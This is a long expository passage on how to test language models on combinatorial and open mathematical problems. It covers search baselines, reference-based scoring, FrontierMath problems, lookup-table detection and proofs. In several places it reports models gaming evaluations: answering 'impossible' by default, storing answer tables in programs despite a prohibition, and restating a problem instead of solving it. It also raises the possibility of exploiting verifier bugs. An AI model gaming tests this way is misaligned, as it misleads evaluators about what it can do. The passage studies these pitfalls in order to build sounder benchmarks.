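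Both difficulties arise with cap sets, where the aim is to choose as many points as possible without any three distinct ones summing to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. Mathematicians have proved that the maximum in six dimensions is 112. In ten dimensions there are 59,049 points, and the number of possible sets has 17,776 digits, so exhaustive search is infeasible. In the Endless Exam, Zhang reports that a ten-second heuristic search found 1,140 points and that a programmed construction gives 2,240. The published record is 2,432. All three beat exhaustive search, though the largest set has more than twice as many points as the smallest. The proven upper limit is 5,619, so even the record may be less than half of what is possible.

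### Stronger searchers

How hard an instance is to search depends on the search program. For MathConstraint, Pati and colleagues recorded rough estimates of the number of candidates per instance, with a median of about 5 × 10¹⁸. Trying that many at a million a second would take about 160,000 years, but the solvers that produced the reference answers took a median of 2.5 seconds. Such a solver builds a candidate piece by piece. When a few choices conflict, it records the conflict and skips every other candidate that contains it.

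The benchmark includes only instances that these solvers could finish within an hour, so a solver used as the baseline would score 100% and no model could beat it. If plain enumeration were the baseline, a model that solved the larger instances would look impressive. The appropriate searcher depends on what the tested model can do. A solver is too strong a baseline for a model that answers in writing, because the model can't carry out the millions of steps a solver may take, but a model that can run code may call the solver itself.

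Pati and colleagues also let the models run Python, with solvers installed, for up to eight rounds per instance. The table gives the results for the six models they classify as frontier.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | With tools, cut off after four rounds | Python calls classed as brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | 63.2% | 47% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | 45.3% | 39% |
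| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | 50.2% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | 59.3% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | 28.0% | 61% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% | 70.5% | 33.7% | 60% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 28 points across these six models and about 20 points across all 12 models tested. Claude 4.6 Sonnet gained the most, from 18.5% to 70.5%. The tools supplied computing power and solvers but no general solutions, so on this benchmark a correct answer from a model with tools is weak evidence that the model has one.

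The Claude models mostly wrote their own loops instead of calling a solver. Pati and colleagues classify a program as brute force if it has loops but uses no solver or graph library. This definition probably includes some programs that skip candidates that cannot work or follow a formula, so the last column may overstate how much of the work was plain enumeration.

Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker models, improved for a different reason. Its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 31.9%, but with tools it was right on 96% of the impossible instances and only 4% of the others. A program that always answers "impossible" would get about the same results.

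Accuracy also depends on the number of attempts. For the fourth column of the table, Pati and colleagues counted only the answers in the recorded runs that the model had reached within four rounds. Sonnet's accuracy fell by more than half, and three models did worse than they had without tools. The models might have planned better if they had been told about a limit, so these figures may exaggerate the effect of a smaller one.

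In MathConstraint, the instances that took a solver longest were only slightly harder for models than the others. The correlation between the logarithm of solver time and the models' accuracy was −0.15 without tools and −0.14 with them, so solver time accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. This is some evidence that models don't search as solvers do. But the benchmark mixes 39 types of problem, which could hide a stronger relationship within each type. It also includes only instances that at least one of the six models in the table failed, so many of the easiest are missing. To learn how difficulty grows with size, a tester needs several sizes of the same problem.

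### Counting without listing

Some programs avoid enumeration altogether. *Solving Combinatorial Counting Problems with Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares five programs on counting objects that meet certain conditions. No language model was tested, but the results show how much a baseline's failures depend on its method.

One problem asks for the number of ways to choose a team of four from n people and then a captain from the team. At n = 100 there are 15,684,900 ways, and an enumerating program has to list every one. The symbolic method that Wang and colleagues developed uses the fact that the people are interchangeable. One person is captain, three are ordinary team members and n − 4 are not chosen, so the number of ways to assign the roles is

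n! / (1! · 3! · (n − 4)!)

The program derives calculations of this sort from a formal description of the problem, without anyone giving it the formula.

Wang and colleagues tested eight such families at 20 sizes each, from n = 5 to n = 100, with a limit of 100 seconds per run. The symbolic method solved all 160 instances in about a second each. The two enumerating programs solved 102 and 99, and their running times grew with the number of objects to list. A program that rewrites each problem as a logical formula, with separate variables for each element, solved 114. An older specialised solver managed only 77, partly because the automatic translation could not express three of the families in the solver's language.

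If a tester used one of the enumerating programs as the baseline, its failure at n = 100 might suggest that the instance requires an insight into that particular problem. In fact, a general-purpose program can solve it in a second. (A person did have to write the formal description, which is part of the work that a language model does when it reads a problem in ordinary English.)

The symbolic method can also fail on large instances. In one family, the task is to count the ways to make two selections from a stock of repeated items so that the overlap has a given size. The method solved all six test problems with 12 types of item, two of the six with 16 types, and none with 24, because the polynomials it uses grew to as many as 100 million terms. The fastest searcher can also change with instance size. In a separate test on three families, the formula-based counter was faster on 46 of 60 instances,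 but the symbolic method was faster on all three families at n = 100.

### Scoring against a reference

The Endless Exam, which Zhang published in September 2026, deals with unknown optima by scoring each answer against a reference object. It has 69 instances from 14 families of problems about sets, graphs, codes, colourings and arrangements of points. If a valid answer has size a and the reference has size h, the score is a/h when larger is better and h/a when smaller is better. The score is not capped, so a new record would score more than 1.

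The reference is the best published object for 30 of the instances. For the other 39, it is the best object that Zhang's own programs produced, and better ones have already been published for some of these. A score above 1 on these 39 may therefore mean only that the programs did poorly. One such instance asks for as many strings of length 64 as possible, made from the symbols 0, 1 and 2, such that any three strings have three different symbols in at least one position. The reference has 19,683 strings. With code and web access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced 531,441, for a score of 27. The answer format could not represent more, so the reference may be even weaker than this score indicates.

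Scoring invalid or unfinished answers as 0 can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.72 at medium reasoning effort but only 0.44 at high effort, where 32 of its 69 responses ran out of tokens. The drop probably came from those unfinished responses rather than from a failure to find the method. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0 for a valid set of 19,683 strings because it wrote them in the wrong format.

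### How much a longer search helps

Zhang calls eight of the 14 families "search-resistant", meaning that running the search for 600 seconds instead of 10 improved the baseline by less than 10%. They include cap sets, colourings and several kinds of code.

The baseline also uses programmed constructions, so it can stay the same even when the search improves. For cap sets in ten dimensions, for example, the longer search reached 1,202 points, still far below the construction's 2,240. The largest improvement in any cap-set search was about 18%, with 60 times as much computing.

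The time limit matters a great deal in the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that no three form a very small triangle. Searching for ten minutes instead of ten seconds roughly doubled the area of the smallest triangle on average. With tools, GPT-6 Astra averaged 2.14 on this family against the ten-second baseline, so it would probably score about 1 against the ten-minute baseline. A tester can check whether the search ran long enough by running it for increasing lengths of time and seeing whether the result levels off.

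A search that has levelled off may still be exploring the wrong part of the search space. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared three ways of searching for programs that improve mathematical bounds. One was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system in which language models repeatedly rewrite the most promising programs. The simplest alternative generated many independent programs with a language model and kept the best. With $20 per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. A version that showed the model some of its earlier working programs did so on six.

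The choice of search space mattered more than the search method. On one problem, all three methods reached 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482.

Cap sets are another example. Zhang classes them as search-resistant, but FunSearch set the record of 512 points in eight dimensions by using a language model to search for programs that build the sets. "Search-resistant" therefore describes how particular search programs performed, and a different search might do much better on the same problem.

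### Methods that work at every size without being the best

The construction behind Astra's 12,544-point cap set in 12 dimensions works in any number of dimensions. It combines a cap set A in a dimensions with a cap set B in b dimensions by writing the coordinates of each point of A in front of those of each point of B. The result has |A| × |B| points in a + b dimensions.

To see that the result is a cap set, suppose that three of its points sum to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. Then so do their first parts, which are points of A. These can't all be distinct, because A is a cap set. If two of them equal p, the third must be −2p, which equals p modulo 3, so all three first parts are equal. By the same argument, all three second parts are equal. The three points are therefore identical, so no three distinct points have such a sum.

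The largest cap sets in three, four, five and six dimensions have 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. The table shows the result of combining each with a 112-point set.

| Dimensions | Product | Points | Record used for scoring | Product's score | Astra's score without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 112 × 9 | 1,008 | 1,082 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 112 × 20 | 2,240 | 2,432 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| 11 | 112 × 45 | 5,040 | 5,504 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
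| 12 | 112 × 112 | 12,544 | 12,928 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

Astra's scores match the product's at all four sizes, which is good evidence that it had a single method for them. But it didn't always use that method. Zhang collected two more answers in ten dimensions, and they averaged only 0.88, so at least one fell short of 2,240 points.

The product is a general solution to the problem of building a large cap set in any dimension, but it doesn't give the largest one beyond the smallest sizes, and it falls further behind as the dimension grows. Repeating the 112-point set multiplies the number of points by 112 every six dimensions, or by about 2.195 per dimension. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) studies an extended product, which combines several related cap sets according to a pattern. With the paper's six-dimensional sets, the growth factor can approach 124 every six dimensions, or about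 2.233 per dimension. A family growing at that rate would gain about 11% on the plain product every six dimensions.

The records also change. In November 2026, *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* gave cap sets with 1,104 points in nine dimensions and 5,744 in eleven. The nine-dimensional set consists of three parallel layers. The product of the 512-point FunSearch set and a two-point set has 1,024 points in two layers and leaves the third empty. The new set has two different versions of the 512-point set in the outer layers, arranged so that the middle layer has room for another 80 points.

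The product's scores in nine and eleven dimensions fall to 0.913 and 0.877 against the new records, although the method is the same. The Endless Exam keeps its references fixed within each version so that scores stay comparable.

A model's exact score can show which method it used in other families too. In the Schur problem, the task is to colour the numbers from 1 to N so that x + y = z never holds for three numbers of the same colour, with N as large as possible. A simple way to extend a colouring is to give the numbers from N + 1 to 2N + 1 a new colour and repeat the old colouring on the next N numbers, which reaches 3N + 1. Starting from N = 1 with one colour, this gives 4, 13, 40, 121, 364, 1,093 and 3,280. Zhang's search programs reached exactly the last three values for six, seven and eight colours, both after ten seconds and after 600.

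This rule is optimal for up to three colours, so small instances would not reveal its weakness. With four colours, it reaches 40, but the best possible N is 44. With eight, the record is 5,362. A more general rule combines colourings that reach M and N into one that reaches 2MN + M + N. Combining a four-colour colouring that reaches 44 with others that reach 4, 13 and 44 gives 400, 1,201 and 3,960. Astra's scores without tools for six, seven and eight colours fit those three numbers, so it too was probably using a general rule that isn't the best.

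### How quality changes with size

Zhang's size curves compare a model's answers with the reference as instances grow. On networks with at most three links per point, Astra's score fell to 0.30 at the largest size. Results on the other families were more mixed. The table gives Astra's average score over two answers produced without tools.

| Problem | Sizes tested | Scores, from smallest to largest |
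|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | 6, 8, 10, 12 dimensions | 1.00, 0.91, 0.88, 0.97 |
| Schur colourings | 5, 6, 7, 8 colours | 0.86, 0.75, 0.71, 0.74 |
| As many directions as possible, at least 60° apart | 8, 10, 13, 16 dimensions | 1.00, 0.98, 0.46, 0.53 |
| As few groups of six as possible, such that any three members share a group | 12, 16, 24, 30 members | 1.00, 0.86, 0.94, 0.84 |
| As many numbers up to n as possible, with no three evenly spaced | n = 300; 2,000; 8,000; 32,000 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.04, 1.00 |

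The scores for cap sets and colourings stay fairly level at the larger sizes, probably because good large objects can be built from small ones with simple rules. For the directions problem, one of the two answers in 13 dimensions was invalid, which accounts for much of the drop there. The reference in 16 dimensions comes from the Barnes–Wall lattice, an exceptionally symmetrical arrangement. A model that used the same reasonable method in every dimension would score lower at such a size, so a dip in the curve doesn't necessarily mean its method stopped working.

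The nearly perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because the references for that problem come from Zhang's programs. At n = 32,000 the reference has 1,024 numbers, the same as the set made by taking every number with at most ten digits in base 3, all of them 0 or 1, and adding 1 to each. No three numbers in this set are evenly spaced. If three were, then before the 1s were added they would be numbers x, y and z with x + z = 2y. In base 3, 2y has only the digits 0 and 2, so x and z would have to agree in every digit and be the same number. A score of 1.00 at this size shows that a model can match this simple rule, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it too, despite doing badly on most of the other problems.

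A level curve also doesn't show how close the answers are to the best possible. Astra's cap set in 12 dimensions has 97% as many points as the record, but only 25% as many as the proven upper limit of 50,571. The true maximum could be anywhere between the record and that limit.

### Web access

Zhang also gave three models code execution and web access for up to two hours per instance. On the 30 instances with published records, Astra's average score rose from 0.76 to 0.998. Astra matched 29 of the records, Luna and Opus 5.5 matched 23 each, and no model beat a record.

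In the Schur problem, all three models matched all three records exactly, including the eight-colour record of 5,362, which was published only in 2026. Without web access, none had scored above 0.75 on these instances. If the models had worked out their own constructions, some would probably have fallen slightly short of the records. The most likely explanation is that they found the published constructions online and copied or adapted them, which Zhang's rules allowed. Zhang checked the logs of Opus 5.5 and found no sign that it had opened the benchmark's own files, but it could still have read the papers that reported the records.

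Code execution may also explain some of the improvement, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of web access because the models received both together. Testing the models with code but no web access would help. An object better than any published one would also be strong evidence, since a model couldn't have copied it. Such a result was possible in the September tests, because the cap-set records in nine and eleven dimensions that the models failed to beat were both broken two months later.

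## Asking for a program or proof that covers every size

A tester can ask the model for a general solution directly instead of inferring from separate answers that it has one. The model then has to write a program that takes any n and prints a valid object, or prove that a construction works for every n.

*FrontierMath*, a family of benchmarks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes problems of this kind that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI runs the model's program at sizes that are too large to search and have no known construction, and regards success as "strong evidence that the algorithm implements a general solution". The model is also unlikely to have remembered the answer, since no published one is known, although it may know an existing result that the mathematicians missed.

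### A hypergraph problem that a model solved

A hypergraph consists of points and groups of points, called edges, which can have any size and can overlap. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* asks for hypergraphs with as many points as possible under two conditions. Every point must belong to at least one edge, and for any selection of edges, at most n points may belong to exactly one of the selected edges. H(n) is the largest possible number of points.

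For n = 2, the edges {1, 3} and {2, 3} work. If we select one edge, its two points count. If we select both, only points 1 and 2 count, because point 3 is in both edges. This hypergraph has three points, the maximum for n = 2.

The same idea works for larger n. We combine one hypergraph built for half of n with another built for the other half (rounding one down and the other up if n is odd), then add n/2 new points, rounded down, to every edge of both. A single selected edge has at most n/2 old points, rounded up, so it has at most n points in total. If we select more edges, the new points no longer count, and the two halves together contribute at most n. Repeated halving gives a hypergraph with kₙ points, where k₁₅ is 43 and k₂₀ is 60.

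Exhaustive search stops being useful even at small values of n. In 2022, an undergraduate named Lauren Ostrea wrote a program that ran overnight to show that H(7) is 17, not 18. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, estimates in a write-up that for a hypergraph with 45 points at n = 15, even a selective search would have about 10¹⁶³ candidates to check.

Epoch AI originally set the problem at three levels:

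- The warm-up asked for 64 points at n = 20, which a construction in a master's thesis had already reached.
- The single challenge asked for 66 points at n = 20, which no known construction reached and which was probably too hard to brute-force.
- The full problem asked for a program that beats kₙ by a constant factor for every n from 15 upwards. For n up to 100, it had to finish within ten minutes on a typical laptop.

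GPT-5.2 Pro failed at all three levels. In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price gave the full problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved it. Brian confirmed the solution.

The model's construction divides n into four nearly equal parts instead of two. For n = 12, it takes four hypergraphs built for n = 3 and adds 13 points, with one shared by each of the six pairs of parts, one by each of the four triples, and three by all four parts. Each added point belongs to every edge of the parts that share it. The table shows the effect of selecting a single edge from some of the parts.

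| Parts with a selected edge | Old points that count, at most | Shared points that count | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Choosing several edges from the same part never raises the total above 12. Halving twice also produces four parts, but it adds only 12 points, so the new construction is about 8% larger for large n.

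At n = 20, though, the model's formula gives only 62 points, more than the 60 from halving but fewer than the 64 required in the warm-up. The program therefore solves the full problem but fails the easiest level, so a tester who had used the warm-up as a screen would have rejected a general solution. The thesis construction does better at n = 20, but it doesn't beat kₙ at every n from 15 upwards.

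Epoch AI later gave the full problem to other models, four times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, while GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking did not solve it. Epoch didn't check whether the successful models could also prove that their constructions work for every n. In July it removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, the result was not notable enough.

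### A problem with a growing list of special cases

Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* asks for a program that takes n and builds a network of 4n − 2 points. Any two linked points may have at most n − 2 neighbours in common. For any two unlinked points, at most n − 1 other points may be unlinked to both. (A "book" is a set of triangles that share one side, like pages along a spine, and these conditions limit the number of pages.)

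For n = 2, one can split six points into two groups of three and link each point to every point in the other group. Two linked points then have no neighbours in common, and the only point linked to neither of two unlinked points is the third member of their group.

Cecil Rousseau and James Sheehan proved in 1978 that no network with more than 4n − 2 points can meet the conditions, but whether one with exactly 4n − 2 points exists for every n is still unknown. Wesley (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Book Ramsey Numbers*, gave a construction for infinitely many n. According to Epoch AI's *Ramsey numbers for book graphs*, the known construction works when 2n − 1 is a power of a prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and researchers had also settled every n up to 21. The construction covers 28 of the values of n up to 100, all of them odd.

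Further results arrived during 2026, most of them with the help of language models.

| Reported | New values of n | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Two infinite families, and all remaining n up to 56 | David Turturean, using GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The families came from constructions in the literature and the remaining cases from a search program. |
| 25 June | Apparently another infinite family | An AI system from the company Dualverse AI |
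| 31 July | 70 | Liam Price, using GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
| 13 August | An infinite family that includes 70, 106, 142, 154, 166 and 190 | Station, a system of many AI agents |
| 13 August | 86, 127 and 233 | An improved search method from Station |

On 22 September Epoch AI stopped adding partial results, and in late November it still listed the general problem as unsolved.

The case n = 70 was first solved on its own and turned out two weeks later to belong to an infinite family. A solved case can therefore be the first sign of a general rule, but other solved cases may not be. For all six listed members of the August family, 2n − 1 is prime. If the construction depends on that, it leaves most values of n uncovered, because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Wesley's family has the same limitation, covering 28% of the values up to 100 but less than 8% of those up to a million.

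A patchwork of different methods is a general solution if together they cover every n. GPT-5.4 Pro's hypergraph program uses whichever of two constructions gives more points. In the conversation that Epoch AI published, the model also searched for better hypergraphs for n from 15 to 25 and offered to add them to the program as a table. The program would be just as general with the table, because a proven rule covers all larger sizes. In the book problem, the known rules probably leave infinitely many gaps, so searching them one at a time would never fill them all.

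Sometimes a set of separate solutions is valuable even though nobody expects it to cover every case. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), studies how many directions can all be at least 60° apart from one another, and reports new records in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. The records come from several different kinds of construction. They are good evidence that the AI system used can find structure in particular dimensions, but they don't provide one method for all dimensions.

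A program might also cover every n in the book problem without any insight, by trying all the networks with 4n − 2 points until one meets the conditions. If a valid network always exists, the program will eventually find one, but at n = 21 there are already about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ networks to try. A useful definition of a general solution therefore has to include a time limit. Epoch allows one minute per network for n up to 100.

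### Passing the test without a general rule

The limit applies only to the submitted program, so a model could search for days beforehand and store the results in a table. In the book problem, that table could be small. In many of the known networks, the points form two rings of 2n − 1, and whether two points are linked depends on the distance between their positions. That leaves 4n − 3 yes-or-no choices, so a table with one such network for each n from 2 to 100 would take about 5,000 characters. No one has found all of these networks, but a limit on program length would have to be tight to exclude the table.

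Secret test sizes with no known answer are a better defence if search can't reach them, but its reach is hard to judge in advance. According to Epoch's background document, existing methods would probably reach about n = 30 with days or weeks of computing. By May, Turturean's search program had filled the gaps up to 56, and the Station search later solved isolated cases up to 233. A test at n = 40 would have seemed hard at first, but within months, passing it would no longer have shown whether a model had found a general rule or just searched well.

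A program may also contain a search that happens to finish in time. Measuring the running time at many sizes will often reveal such a search, because the time jumps suddenly or grows rapidly. By contrast, according to GPT-5.4 Pro, its hypergraph program takes time proportional to the length of the output. Running time alone isn't conclusive, because a correct method can be slow and a search can finish quickly by chance.

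Checking can limit the range of the test. It is easy for the book problem, where at n = 100 the checker counts the shared neighbours or non-neighbours of each of 79,003 pairs of points. In the hypergraph problem, a naive checker has to try every selection of edges, about a million for 20 edges and 10³⁰ for 100, so large outputs need a more efficient checker or a proof. In July 2026 Epoch AI withdrew a problem that asked for an algorithm to recognise a certain class of knots, because its verifier could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

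#### Looking for tables

One way to detect stored answers is to read the program. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on writing Python programs to compute terms of sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The prompt prohibited lookup tables. GPT-4o then read each program, and any program it flagged for using one scored zero.

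GPT-4o agreed with a human judge on 86% of programs at first, and on 95% of a new set after the researchers showed it six examples with the human's decisions. The table gives the share of programs GPT-4o flagged on recently added sequences, with 250 in each group.

| Model | Flagged, easy sequences | Flagged, hard sequences | Every tested term correct, hard sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8% | 66.7% | 0.4% |
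| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.8% | 37.6% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| o3 | 2.4% | 12.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

With a 5% disagreement rate, the small figures for easy sequences could be mostly false alarms, but most of the figures for hard sequences are too high for false alarms to be the main explanation. GPT-5 used no tables but still got every term right on only 4.4% of the hard sequences, so the absence of a table is weak evidence that a program contains the right rule.

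Most models used tables more often on the oldest hard sequences in the encyclopedia than on recent ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 55.0%. This may be because models have seen the older sequences more often in training and can recall more of their terms.

It isn't always clear what counts as a table. Nobody would object to a program that stores the first three terms because it computes each later term from the previous three. Some of the hard sequences also consist of numbers that mathematicians needed enormous amounts of computing to find, and a model that must print such a number within four seconds can do little except store it. O'Malley and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is partly subjective.

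#### Testing later terms

A tester can also run programs at sizes that a table is unlikely to include. In *UTMath*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built 1,053 problems from OEIS sequences. OEIS typically lists fewer than 100 terms of each sequence, so they used its reference programs to calculate later ones. For each sequence, they added the last ten terms that the program could reach within ten seconds, up to the millionth term.

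GPT-4o's programs passed on 34.95% of the problems when tested on only the listed terms, and on 26.93% when the later terms were added. So almost a quarter of the programs that passed on the listed terms failed on the later ones. Across the eight models compared, this share ranged from 17% to 27%.

A program can fail these tests because its stored table runs out, its pattern is false, or it is correct but exceeds the time limit. UTMath counts all three as failures, which suits its aim of rewarding efficient solutions. A tester who wants to know whether the model has a general solution should separate wrong answers from timeouts, since a slow program may still contain a correct rule.

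The prompt also affects how fast the program runs, so a slow program may be due to the prompt. When the models had to work through the mathematics before they saw any instruction to write code, their programs ran faster. Qwen2.5-72B's average run time fell from 5.88 to 4.31 seconds on problems it solved with both prompts, although its pass rate fell slightly, from 23.48% to 22.17%.

Later terms make the test stronger, but some patterns, such as the one in Pólya's conjecture, fail only far beyond a million.

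### Using a slow program to check a fast one

Exhaustive search can help check a program meant to work for every size. The tester writes a second program that tries every possibility, then runs both programs on many small inputs and compares the results. Any difference means at least one is wrong. The exhaustive program is too slow for large inputs, but it is usually much simpler, so it should be easier to get right.

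In early 2025, language models were poor at finding inputs on which an incorrect program gives the wrong answer. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and tested models on them. In one version, the models wrote a random input generator and an exhaustive program to compare answers against, and the search ran for up to two minutes. In another, a known correct solution replaced the exhaustive program. The table shows how often each approach succeeded.

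| Model | Asked directly for a failing input | Random search with the model's own exhaustive program | Random search with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.9% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 8.6% | 8.3% | Not reported |

The correct solution helped mainly because the models' exhaustive programs were often wrong. On average, 35% of the searches using those programs ended with an input that didn't expose an error. In 86% of these cases, the exhaustive program had given a wrong answer, which raised a false alarm. Such false alarms occurred in about 30% of all the searches, and this rate was similar for the strongest and weakest models.

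Such errors can also make a brute-force baseline too weak, so the search program needs checking even if its code looks too simple to be wrong.

The low success rates partly reflect how the benchmark was made. Sinha and colleagues started from 403 incorrect programs and removed 58 that random testing against a correct solution could expose within a minute. The 324 that remained had already survived the same kind of check that the models then had to use, so such checks would catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

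They also removed 21 programs with a deliberate error that appears only when the input contains one particular, unlikely number. Random testing would almost never find such an error, though a person reading the code could spot it easily. A program that fails at a single value of n poses the same difficulty, so the tester needs to read the code as well as run it, and ideally have a proof.

### What a proof adds

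GPT-5.4 Pro supplied its hypergraph program with a proof that the construction has at least (57/56)kₙ points for every n ≥ 15. For n from 15 to 59, the model calculated the numbers directly. The ratio is smallest at n = 32, where the construction has 114 points and kₙ is 112.

From n = 60 onwards, each of the four parts is at least 15. If the bound holds for the parts, it also holds for the whole, because the construction adds enough shared points. The cases up to 59 therefore establish the bound up to about four times that size, and repeating the argument extends it to every larger n. Without this argument, the same calculations would not rule out the advantage disappearing at n = 60.

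The proof also made it possible to improve the construction. Barreto and Price asked the model how far it could raise the bound, and it extended the method from four parts to any number. As n grows, the ratio of the resulting number of points to an upper bound that Brian had already proved with Paul Larson approaches 1. Brian wrote that he had wondered whether this approach might work but that it had seemed hard to carry out.

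A written proof can contain mistakes, so someone has to check it. Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* describes a Lean proof of about 6,300 lines, based on the model's written proof. It proves a factor of 26/25 for every n ≥ 15, using a stronger construction than the model's first one. At n = 15 this guarantees 45 points, while the first program produces 44.

The Lean proof covers the theorem about hypergraphs but not the accompanying Python program, where a programming error could still produce an invalid hypergraph. Tests remain useful for finding such errors, even when nobody doubts the construction. The formal statement also has to match the question, as shown by the Putnam problem that GPT-5.4 answered by restating it.

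Epoch AI decided not to require Lean for its open problems because large parts of mathematics are not yet available in it, a solution may need concepts that are hard to express in it, and models might exploit bugs. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a newer benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom, requires a proof or disproof in Lean for each of its 68 open problems, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem.

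A proof doesn't always provide a usable method. Someone might prove that a valid network exists for every n in the book problem without showing how to build one. A program that tries every network would then be guaranteed to find one eventually at every size, but it would still be too slow to use at n = 21. To rule out both a pattern that only happens to work at the sizes tested and a search that takes too long, the tester has to ask for an efficient program and a proof that it always works.
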